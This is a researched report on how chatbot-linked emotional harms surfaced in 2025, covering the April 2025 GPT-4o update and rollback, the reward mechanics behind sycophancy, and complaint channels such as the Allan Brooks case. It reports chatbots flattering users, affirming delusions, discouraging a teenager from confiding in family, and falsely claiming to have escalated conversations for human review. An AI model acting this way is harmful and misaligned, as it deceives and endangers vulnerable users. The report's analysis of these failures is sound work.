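# How emotional harms from chatbots came to light in 2025

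## The harms, the products and what counts as discovery

A chatbot is a program that holds a written or spoken conversation with its user. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known chatbots have run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. Hundreds of millions of people use them for schoolwork, coding, advice and company. During 2025 the public learned that some of these people had come to harm during long conversations. Some lost touch with reality, some came to depend on the chatbot, and some killed themselves. These harms came to light through several discovery channels: complaints from users, press investigations, lawsuits, support groups, clinicians, and the companies' own statistical analysis of chat logs.

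### Four kinds of harm

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The harm is the distress or reckless conduct that this tendency feeds. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) records an exchange in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

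A delusional spiral is a run of conversations in which a user's false belief grows while the chatbot affirms or elaborates it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a corporate recruiter in Toronto. ChatGPT convinced him that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and that he should warn national security agencies. Journalists and social media users often call such episodes "AI psychosis". Mental health experts explain in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* that this is an informal label, not a clinical diagnosis. Psychosis usually involves hallucinations or disorganised thought as well as delusions. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues found clear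 delusions in the cases they analysed but none of those other symptoms.

The third harm is suicide and self-harm. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. At times the chatbot suggested a crisis line, but at other times it discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him practical instructions.

Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT they like talking to it more than to real people. Enjoying a chatbot or using it every day is not enough to meet the definition.

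One person can suffer several of these harms at once. Raine's conversations concerned suicide, and they also pulled him away from his family. OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one type of risk, so adding up its figures for the separate categories would count some people more than once.

### Assistants and companions

ChatGPT and its competitor, Anthropic's Claude, are general assistants, so the same program will correct an essay, debug code or discuss a divorce. ChatGPT features far more in the events of 2025. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review of the medical literature, puts its traffic at 18 billion messages a week by July of that year.

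Replika and Character.AI are companion apps. Replika gives the user an artificial friend, which for many becomes a romantic partner. Character.AI lets people talk with fictional characters or imitations of real people, many of them created by other users. The death of one of its users, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, led to an early lawsuit. The relationship is the product in a companion app, so its maker has reason to expect attachment from the start, while the maker of an assistant may consider attachment a side effect or not think about it.

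The two have become harder to tell apart. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a series of updates in early 2025 made ChatGPT behave like a friend and confidant. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent it had not seen a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

### How approval turns into flattery

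Developers train a chatbot in stages. The model first learns from a large body of text, then from examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Part of the reward commonly comes from human preferences. People compare two answers and pick the better one, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. If people pick the flattering answer a little too often, the reward model learns to reward flattery.

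Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in human comparisons of answers that Anthropic had collected to train for helpfulness. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from them. The model was correct 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. All else equal, people favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs.

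A small bias in the reward can become a larger one in the chatbot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this for an idealised form of the training. If an answer receives reward r, training multiplies its original probability by e^(βr), where β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. If a model endorses a user's false belief in half of its answers, endorsing receives one point more than correcting, and β is 1, the model will endorse the belief about 73% of the time after training. If it originally endorsed the belief in only 2% of its answers, the same reward would raise that to about 5%. The shift therefore depends on the gap in reward and on how evenly the model's answers were split before training.

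OpenAI's explanation of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, fits this account. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Approval is unlikely to be the whole cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training and found sycophancy mostly in place before the developers used any preference data. Training on preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models were small, though, and much of their earlier training text came from larger chatbots that had gone through preference training, so approval may still have contributed indirectly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*,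 Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found only a weak overall preference for validation, often strongest where agreement was warranted. The results evidently depend on who does the rating and under what instructions. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters in one collection clearly favoured the more validating answer, while annotators in another slightly preferred the less validating one.

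### Long conversations and memory

A chatbot bases each reply partly on the earlier conversation, which may include several hundred messages about a secret mission. Safety training can also become less effective in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, after many messages over a long period, gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

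Memory carries material from one conversation into the next, usually as stored notes about the user. In May 2025 OpenAI said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later approximated memory in tests of 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before a message designed to invite undeserved agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Length alone did not raise the rate. A long stretch of unrelated science and coding questions lowered it slightly, while a long conversation with personal content raised it by about 2 points. Because the users were synthetic, these figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often real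 users encounter the problem.

Long conversations also make harm harder to see. As OpenAI explains in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something different after earlier signs of distress, and those signs may be in another conversation. A person or program that checks messages one at a time can miss a danger that a relative reading the whole transcript would notice.

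### Association and cause

A report that someone was harmed while using a chatbot does not show that the chatbot caused the harm. Psychosis has many triggers, including drugs, trauma, sleep deprivation and illnesses such as schizophrenia. A person who is already becoming unwell may also turn to a chatbot more often, in which case heavy use is a symptom. Some cases will also be coincidences because so many people use chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users resembled the general population, even the lower figure would mean 40 million people, some of whom would fall ill in any year with or without a chatbot. Clinicians worry because a small added risk across 40 million people would still harm many of them.

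Causes can also combine. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a clinical case report, describes a man who used a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. He was diagnosed with psychosis triggered by a substance, but the chatbot reframed his symptoms as a spiritual awakening, and that idea became a considerable part of his delusions. The chatbot could have shaped or prolonged an illness that it did not start. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose what they call a provisional mechanism, in which a user's vulnerability and habits of use interact with the model's sycophancy and tendency to invent facts.

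Surveys have not settled whether chatbot use or vulnerability to psychosis comes first. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) found that young adults at risk of psychosis were much more likely to report delusion-like experiences with chatbots. They questioned participants only once, so their data cannot show which came first, and they claim no causal effect.

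### Four stages of discovery

Because a report, a proof and a count are such different things, it helps to divide discovery into four stages.

- A first signal is the earliest documented sign of a harm, before anyone has confirmed it, explained it or measured how common it is.
- Confirmation of a case means that someone other than the person who raised the alarm has checked what happened, for instance by reading the transcript or examining the patient.
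- Attribution ties the harm to something the chatbot did, such as endorsing a delusion, and gives grounds for thinking that this contributed.
- Measurement of prevalence estimates the share of users, conversations or messages that show the harm in a given period.

The most useful channel at one stage of discovery can be useless at another. An email from a frightened user is easy to send and may arrive before any other evidence, but it doesn't show the company whether the story is true or how many other users have had similar experiences. A reporter or a psychiatrist can confirm a case. A lawsuit can bring out transcripts and internal documents that help establish whether the chatbot contributed to the harm, although the complaint itself is only one side's allegation. Companies are best placed to measure how common a harm is, because only they hold all their users' conversations. They usually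 use aggregate log analysis, in which a program labels or groups many users' conversations and reports totals. The program detects only what it was designed to look for, and the logs contain only conversations, so they may not show that a user was later hospitalized or died.

The stages need not come in order, and a company can reach one long before the public does. In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. The emails were a first signal for OpenAI, but the public could not see them.

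### Warnings before 2025

An early sign of emotional reliance on chatbots came in 2020, five years before the subject reached the front pages. The companion app Replika then ran on a language model that OpenAI rented out to other developers. Many users fell in love with their companions, and use of the app boomed during the pandemic. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote in online forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

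Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model herself with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes responded with disturbing, detailed guidance. Her test revealed this behavior without any confirmed case of harm to a user. Staff debated in memos and on Slack whether to let Replika use the technology. Krueger and others thought it was risky, while their opponents argued that adults should be free to do as they wished. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later said that some harm to users had been foreseen.

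A researcher described the danger of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing search engine, which used OpenAI's technology, made threatening comments in long conversations and declared its love to a newspaper columnist. These incidents set off another discussion inside OpenAI about models that might manipulate people.

The warning about delusions came from outside the industry, in an August 2023 editorial for the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard argued there that chatbots could endanger people prone to psychosis. He based this prediction on his own use of the programs and what he called a gut feeling, and Dolan (2025) recalls in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that it sounded speculative at the time. Letters followed from users and especially from their relatives. Østergaard returned to the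 subject in the summer of 2025 with *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". He was by then "quite certain" that chatbots could cause delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, but he called his own opinion uninteresting and asked for case reports, interviews with patients and experiments to test the link.

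## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and its rollback

Sycophancy drew wide public attention in the last week of April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the new version within five days. Outsiders know more about this release than about most because OpenAI published two accounts of it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries later interviewed current and former employees. Before the release, OpenAI had statistics on how users reacted to the model, and they supported releasing it.

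### The checks before release

OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately and then combine them in one model. The April update included changes to memory, the use of user feedback and the freshness of the data. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have made the model sycophantic, an effect that testing the changes separately could not have revealed.

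The engineers built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. One of these, called HH internally, became the April update. It went through four kinds of checks.

Offline evaluations put a fixed set of prompts to a model and score the answers. OpenAI used them to test mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. These evaluations detect only the faults they are designed to detect, and OpenAI's release process had none for sycophancy, so the good results it reported for HH had little bearing on flattery. Under its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, the models were not supposed to be sycophantic. Researchers at the company were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the company's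 admission that it had lacked a sycophancy test and said he hoped it would now test for every goal in the Spec. Suitable tests were not hard to find, as Georgetown Law lists public datasets made for the purpose, including one from Anthropic.

Safety evaluations could block a release. They mostly tested whether malicious users could get the model to do direct harm, though they also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. A model that praises a bad business plan or a growing delusion can pass these tests, because the user has no malicious intent and may never ask a question that looks dangerous. For its most advanced models and for risky new products, OpenAI added red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI has not said whether HH went through red teaming, but it probably did not, since the company expected "a fairly subtle update".

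The third check was the "vibe check", in which experienced model designers talk with a new model and judge how it behaves. People can notice faults that nobody has written a test for, and some did here, but accounts differ on how clearly they identified the problem. OpenAI wrote in May that some testers had found the model slightly "off" and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

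Both accounts could be true if the staff discussed sycophancy without recording it as a test result. OpenAI concedes that it had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Nobody has published the testers' notes or the messages in the channel, so it is unclear how strong the warning was.

### What the A/B test measured

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. How often users returned had by then become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update.

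None of these measures can distinguish users who return for good advice from those who return for praise. Averages also hide rare harms. If 10,000 people had tried HH and it had reinforced delusions in ten of them, those ten would hardly have changed the average. They might even have improved it, since people in a delusional spiral often use the chatbot for hours every day and may rate it highly.

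Users can also like flattery in a single answer but tire of it after a week. Fortune quoted one observer who thought that the more flattering answer would probably win a side-by-side comparison, but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a similar explanation. The company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for about three days in November 2023, called sycophancy the inevitable result of shaping a model's personality with A/B tests, and said that Microsoft's Copilot had the same problem. He supplied no measurements, and a test that counted harmful agreement as well as approval might give a different result.

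The managers had good scores from the offline evaluations and the A/B test, but some expert testers had doubts. They released HH because users had liked it. In his newsletter essay *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimated that OpenAI's checks produced hundreds of separate signals, nearly all favourable, and argued that researchers habitually trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call". Georgetown Law's brief lists other questions the company had left open, including who authorised the release and what results a model needed to pass.

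### How a new reward could undo an old restraint

OpenAI had also used approval in training HH, by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several reward signals that it combines into a score. The company found these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because it may mean that an answer was correct or only that it was pleasant to read.

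The rating also comes from the person whose ideas the answer praised. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had pointed out that developers can collect preferences either from the person who wrote the prompt or from someone else, and that few researchers had studied the difference. Lambert, who quotes him, thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone comparing two assessments of another person's novel has less reason to favour the more flattering one.

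Adding a new reward signal can weaken an old one even if the old one does not change. Let the total reward be R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, where r₁ is the primary signal, r₂ is the thumbs signal, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. OpenAI has not published its weights, so these numbers are invented. At first only the primary signal counts, and it scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one. Then the developers reduce its weight to 0.6 and give the thumbs signal a weight of 0.4. If users' ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead, its total advantage is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2, so training now rewards flattery even though the primary signal still penalises it. Under the formula of Shapira and colleagues, with β equal to 1, a model that initially flattered in half of its answers would end up flattering in about 27% of them under the old reward and about 55% under the new one.

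OpenAI says that the update weakened the primary signal used in training, and thinks that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company similarly concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

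Lambert supposes that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict thumbs ratings, and that this model proved too easy to exploit. OpenAI has confirmed neither point. It also has not published a comparison with the same model trained without the thumbs signal, which would settle the cause.

It is also unclear how new the practice was. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, understood the May account to mean that the company had never before used thumbs data as an additional reward. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that it had waited so long, noting that it had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years (Willison, 2025). But in its first account, OpenAI presented thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. Perhaps it had used the ratings less directly before.

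### From rollout to rollback

The sequence of events is fairly well established.

- On Thursday 24 April OpenAI began the rollout.
- On Friday 25 April it completed the rollout, and Sam Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The same day a user complained there that GPT-4o had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman agreed and promised a fix.
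- Over the weekend users filled X and Reddit with examples while OpenAI monitored the new version. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided to withdraw it. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation.
- On Monday 28 April staff met in an improvised war room in San Francisco, and the company started to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.
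- On Tuesday 29 April Altman reported that free users had the old version back and that paying users would have it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).
- On Friday 2 May OpenAI published its longer account.

The change to the system prompt caused some confusion about what had gone wrong. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on Monday that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. Willison compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts. The old one told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction had not caused the problem, although it had appeared to, and that the new prompt was a stopgap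 until the rollback. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, had already written on X that new instructions will not simply remove sycophancy once training has built it into a model.

### What the first users saw

On Saturday 26 April, a Reddit user posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT began its reply with "Dude" and told the user they were "1000% right". The post received more than 26,000 upvotes in two days, according to Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o Glazing Users* (2025), a chronology of such posts ("glazing" is slang for excessive praise). On Sunday, another user complained to ChatGPT about its flattery and posted the reply, in which ChatGPT congratulated him on having more self-awareness than most people.

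Some users tested ChatGPT's flattery with small experiments. Josh Whiton asked, in deliberately misspelled English, what his IQ was. ChatGPT put it at 130 to 145, higher than that of at least 98% of people, though nothing in the question suggested unusual intelligence. Such results did not always repeat. *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (The Star, 2025) describes a test in which the reporter asked whether they were among the most impressive people alive and got a more restrained compliment than an X user had received for the same question. OpenAI may have changed the system prompt by then, and answers also vary with chance and with what ChatGPT has saved about a user.

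Other posts were more alarming, including the exchange about stopped medication and radio signals. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) traces that exchange to @AISafetyMemes, an account that often criticises AI, and describes the message as an example prompt. It was probably a test, not written by someone who was ill. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report about another user, who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them. If the screenshots are genuine, they show that the model would endorse dangerous ideas, but not that anyone had acted on its answers.

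Accounts of ordinary use were rarer and mostly second-hand. One Reddit user had a friend who was asking ChatGPT about relationship problems. The chatbot had been good at this in the past, the user wrote, but now agreed with every negative thought and told the friend to break up. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher, wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that after the update his inbox received at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" a day as usual. Leahy called this purely anecdotal. If his impression was right, his correspondents believed what they wrote and were not testing the chatbot, much like the people whose emails had puzzled OpenAI's leaders in March.

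### Who noticed first

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong with HH before its public release. Theirs is the earliest documented warning about this version, but it stayed inside the company and did not stop the release. Users in the A/B test also had HH early, but their ratings counted in its favour. The public first learned of the problem from people who posted their own conversations.

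Users were complaining about GPT-4o's flattery before HH. The user who wrote that the model had "lately" been a yes-man posted within about a day of the start of the rollout, so they may well have meant an earlier version. Another X user joked that people had asked for less of a yes-man and OpenAI had done the opposite. Know Your Meme records complaints from before the update, and eWeek traced the problem to an update of 27 March. The April version seems to have made the flattery so obvious that tens of thousands of people recognised it at once.

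It is less clear what persuaded OpenAI to act. The company says it spent two days watching "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", and that the problem was clear by Sunday. It has not said what those signals were or which of them changed. "User feedback" could mean thumbs-down ratings, messages to customer support or posts on X. Hill and Valentino-DeVries credit OpenAI's "most vocal users", who complained right away. The dates partly support this, since Altman publicly admitted the fault on Friday, before the company had finished its two days of monitoring. OpenAI also thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". Public complaints were therefore very probably an important cause of the decision, though internal data may have confirmed them.

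In a smaller rollback six weeks later, in June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Aggregate data can evidently reveal a bad release quickly if a company tracks the right measure. OpenAI has never credited an automated alarm for the April decision, and it probably had none for flattery, since it had not tested for it before release.

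The angry users were not a representative sample. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* observed that many of them knew a good deal about AI and enjoyed catching the chatbot out, while plenty of other people seemed to like the sycophancy. The A/B test may have measured average taste correctly, but it failed as a safety check because OpenAI treated approval as evidence that the model was good for its users. A remark by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, which Lambert quotes, fits April 2025 well. Bezos said that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the company is usually measuring the wrong thing.

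### The version that came back

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and explain even subtle changes to users. Mowshowitz welcomed the candour but noted that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. He also objected that the company tests for particular faults it has already thought of, so the next unexpected fault could get through the same way. Georgetown Law found in July that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

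The rollback returned users to what OpenAI described as "an earlier version of GPT‑4o with more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, which the company had released in late March. Altman had posted on 27 April that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", which would include GG, the update before HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count GG among the sycophantic versions. They report that OpenAI did not want to go back any further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding.

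GG had also been popular in comparisons. On 27 March Willison reported that the latest GPT-4o had just reached second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. That ranking also depends on approval, so OpenAI could not have learned from it that the model was flattering people.

The rollback removed the most blatant flattery, which ended the jokes and screenshots that had alerted the public. The March emails and Adam Raine's first conversations about suicide predate HH, so the rollback could not end the harms that had already begun. HH was available to the public for about four days, while some users had conversations lasting weeks or months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who returned to the chatbot for many hours a day throughout the spring and summer, with devastating results. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI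 replaced it with GPT-5, a less validating model. OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

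## Complaints to companies, forums and regulators

In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who said they had had incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them as no person ever had, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Most of the writers were not complaining, and many of their messages would have looked like praise from happy customers if read one at a time. Together, the emails were a warning because a number of strangers were making the same improbable claim at the same time.

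Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that this put the behaviour "on our radar" as something the company had not seen before. Nobody has published the emails, their number or what the lieutenants found. At the time OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so the lieutenants had no routine way to find out how many other users were having similar conversations. About a month later OpenAI released HH.

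Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI came to understand the problem from accounts of troubling conversations that it received by email or found online, a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the failed April update. In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff what his team was doing to protect vulnerable users. Afterwards, some colleagues told him about the difficult experiences of their relatives and friends. If any of those experiences involved ChatGPT, some employees already knew of cases that had never gone through a complaint channel.

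### Forum posts and moderators

Other people known for their work on AI were getting similar mail. Connor Leahy noticed more "universal theories" in his inbox after the April update. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes messages from people frightened by their chatbot conversations. They write to its author, who often writes about the psychology of language models. Many want reassurance or guidance, and the chatbot is always ChatGPT. After seeing so many of these messages, the author had "kind of learned to tune it out".

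This kind of delusion started getting attention on public forums in early May, according to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*. Moderators of r/accelerate, a Reddit community that favours rapid progress in AI, announced that they had quietly banned more than 100 people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, or had created or become a god. They had seen an increase in such users that month, and one moderator blamed language models that flatter unstable people.

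Moderators, unlike a worried partner, can see a pattern across many strangers. But these moderators judged people by their posts alone and called them "schizoposters". Their count may include pranksters, people with eccentric theories and people with several accounts. A ban also doesn't alert the company that runs the chatbot, and it may leave the banned person with fewer people to talk to. The public learned of the bans only because the moderators announced them and a news site reported the announcement.

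The Philadelphia Inquirer noted in August that friends or family had documented some of the incidents then circulating on social media, typically delusions of grandeur or paranoid feelings after lengthy conversations with chatbots. Such posts can include details that the user might not report, such as a change in sleep or behaviour at home. But readers usually see neither the transcript nor the person, so they cannot tell whether the chatbot started the delusion or reinforced it, or whether the user merely mentioned it in the chat.

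Friends sometimes discover a problem by accident. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes a man who asked on social media for a second opinion on a programming project. A friend offered to look at the code and found that none of it made sense. Only someone who examined the code could have seen the problem. Futurism reports that affected people also found each other on Reddit before they formed a support group.

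### Allan Brooks's reports

ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter, that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. His attempts to raise the alarm are unusually well documented. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read more than a million words of his conversations with ChatGPT and published an analysis in October 2025. Brooks also sued OpenAI, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes many of the messages. The complaint gives only Brooks's side, and the news reports about his dealings with OpenAI all draw on Adler's analysis, so they don't independently confirm it.

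In May 2025, before Brooks warned anyone about ChatGPT, the chatbot told him that his theory could crack the encryption that protects payments and private communications. He sent warnings about this to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and other bodies. According to the complaint, ChatGPT helped him draft the emails and advised him to add "independent security researcher" to his LinkedIn profile so that people would take him more seriously. The lack of a reply fed his delusion, because ChatGPT then told him that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable".

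Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, according to the complaint, and it reassured him each time. On 19 May he told it that his brother thought he was experiencing some sort of mania. It replied that he was neither manic nor delusional, and that he did not need his brother to believe him. Brooks finally described his discoveries to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at close to zero. By 24 May ChatGPT also said that none of it had been real.

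Brooks then tried to report the problem to OpenAI, first by asking ChatGPT to do it. The chatbot promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT answered that language such as "I'm in distress" automatically triggered a critical moderation flag, and that it had also triggered one manually. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) adds that ChatGPT repeatedly claimed to have marked the conversation for human review as a serious incident.

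All of this was false. ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged a conversation, as Adler explains in Wilkins's *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years but found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added such a function. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

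A language model can produce such a promise without any plan to deceive. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* gives the example of a chatbot without web access that, when asked to search the web, may write text that looks like a search. Similarly, a chatbot asked to file a report can write the text that would follow a real one. Most users don't know which functions the chatbot has, so they can't tell whether it has really done what they asked. The essay recommends that companies publish a list of real features and warn users that the model is making up anything else.

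Like Brooks, a chronically ill user in Pennsylvania received this kind of promise. The user complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in April that ChatGPT had claimed to be contacting human support every hour and had told the user to rest because help was coming. According to the complaint, the user's blood pressure rose to dangerous levels during the wait. A false acknowledgement like this can be worse than a missing report button, because the user may stop looking for a real way to reach the company, and the company never learns that anyone complained.

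Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff several times. He told them that ChatGPT had had "a severe psychological impact" on him, described the harm in detail and included excerpts from the conversations. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that the replies became increasingly generic. One explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. According to Adler, support did not pass the case to Trust & Safety, the OpenAI team that Brooks had asked ChatGPT to alert.

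By this point Brooks had overcome most of the obstacles to a complaint by recognising the harm, finding the right company and supplying evidence. His report apparently went no further because support staff treated it as a question about settings. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress. That answer does not explain why support staff handled the report as they did. Adler recommended that OpenAI staff its support teams with people trained to handle such reports.

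Brooks's correspondence alone cannot show how OpenAI treated other users. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* reports a similar allegation by Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective. He sued in May 2026 and claims that the company did not respond to four suicide notifications sent in 2025. Brooks's suit joined a coordinated proceeding in California in February 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. The New York Times had made his story public by then.

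### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces consumer protection law in the United States. It stores complaints in Consumer Sentinel, a database for law enforcement agencies. Journalists obtained some of the complaints through public records requests.

Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, published after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, reports that the FTC had received 93 complaints about ChatGPT over the previous year. Some people could not cancel a subscription or had fallen for a fake ChatGPT site, and one had followed bad advice about feeding a puppy. Gizmodo printed eight complaints, dated February to July 2025, that it chose for their relevance to mental health. Seven allege delusions or serious distress in the person complaining or a relative. The eighth came from a self-described AI researcher who said ChatGPT had "admitted" that it was dangerous.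 So at least 7 of the 93 complaints, or about 8%, alleged serious psychological harm. The number may be higher, since Gizmodo did not print the rest.

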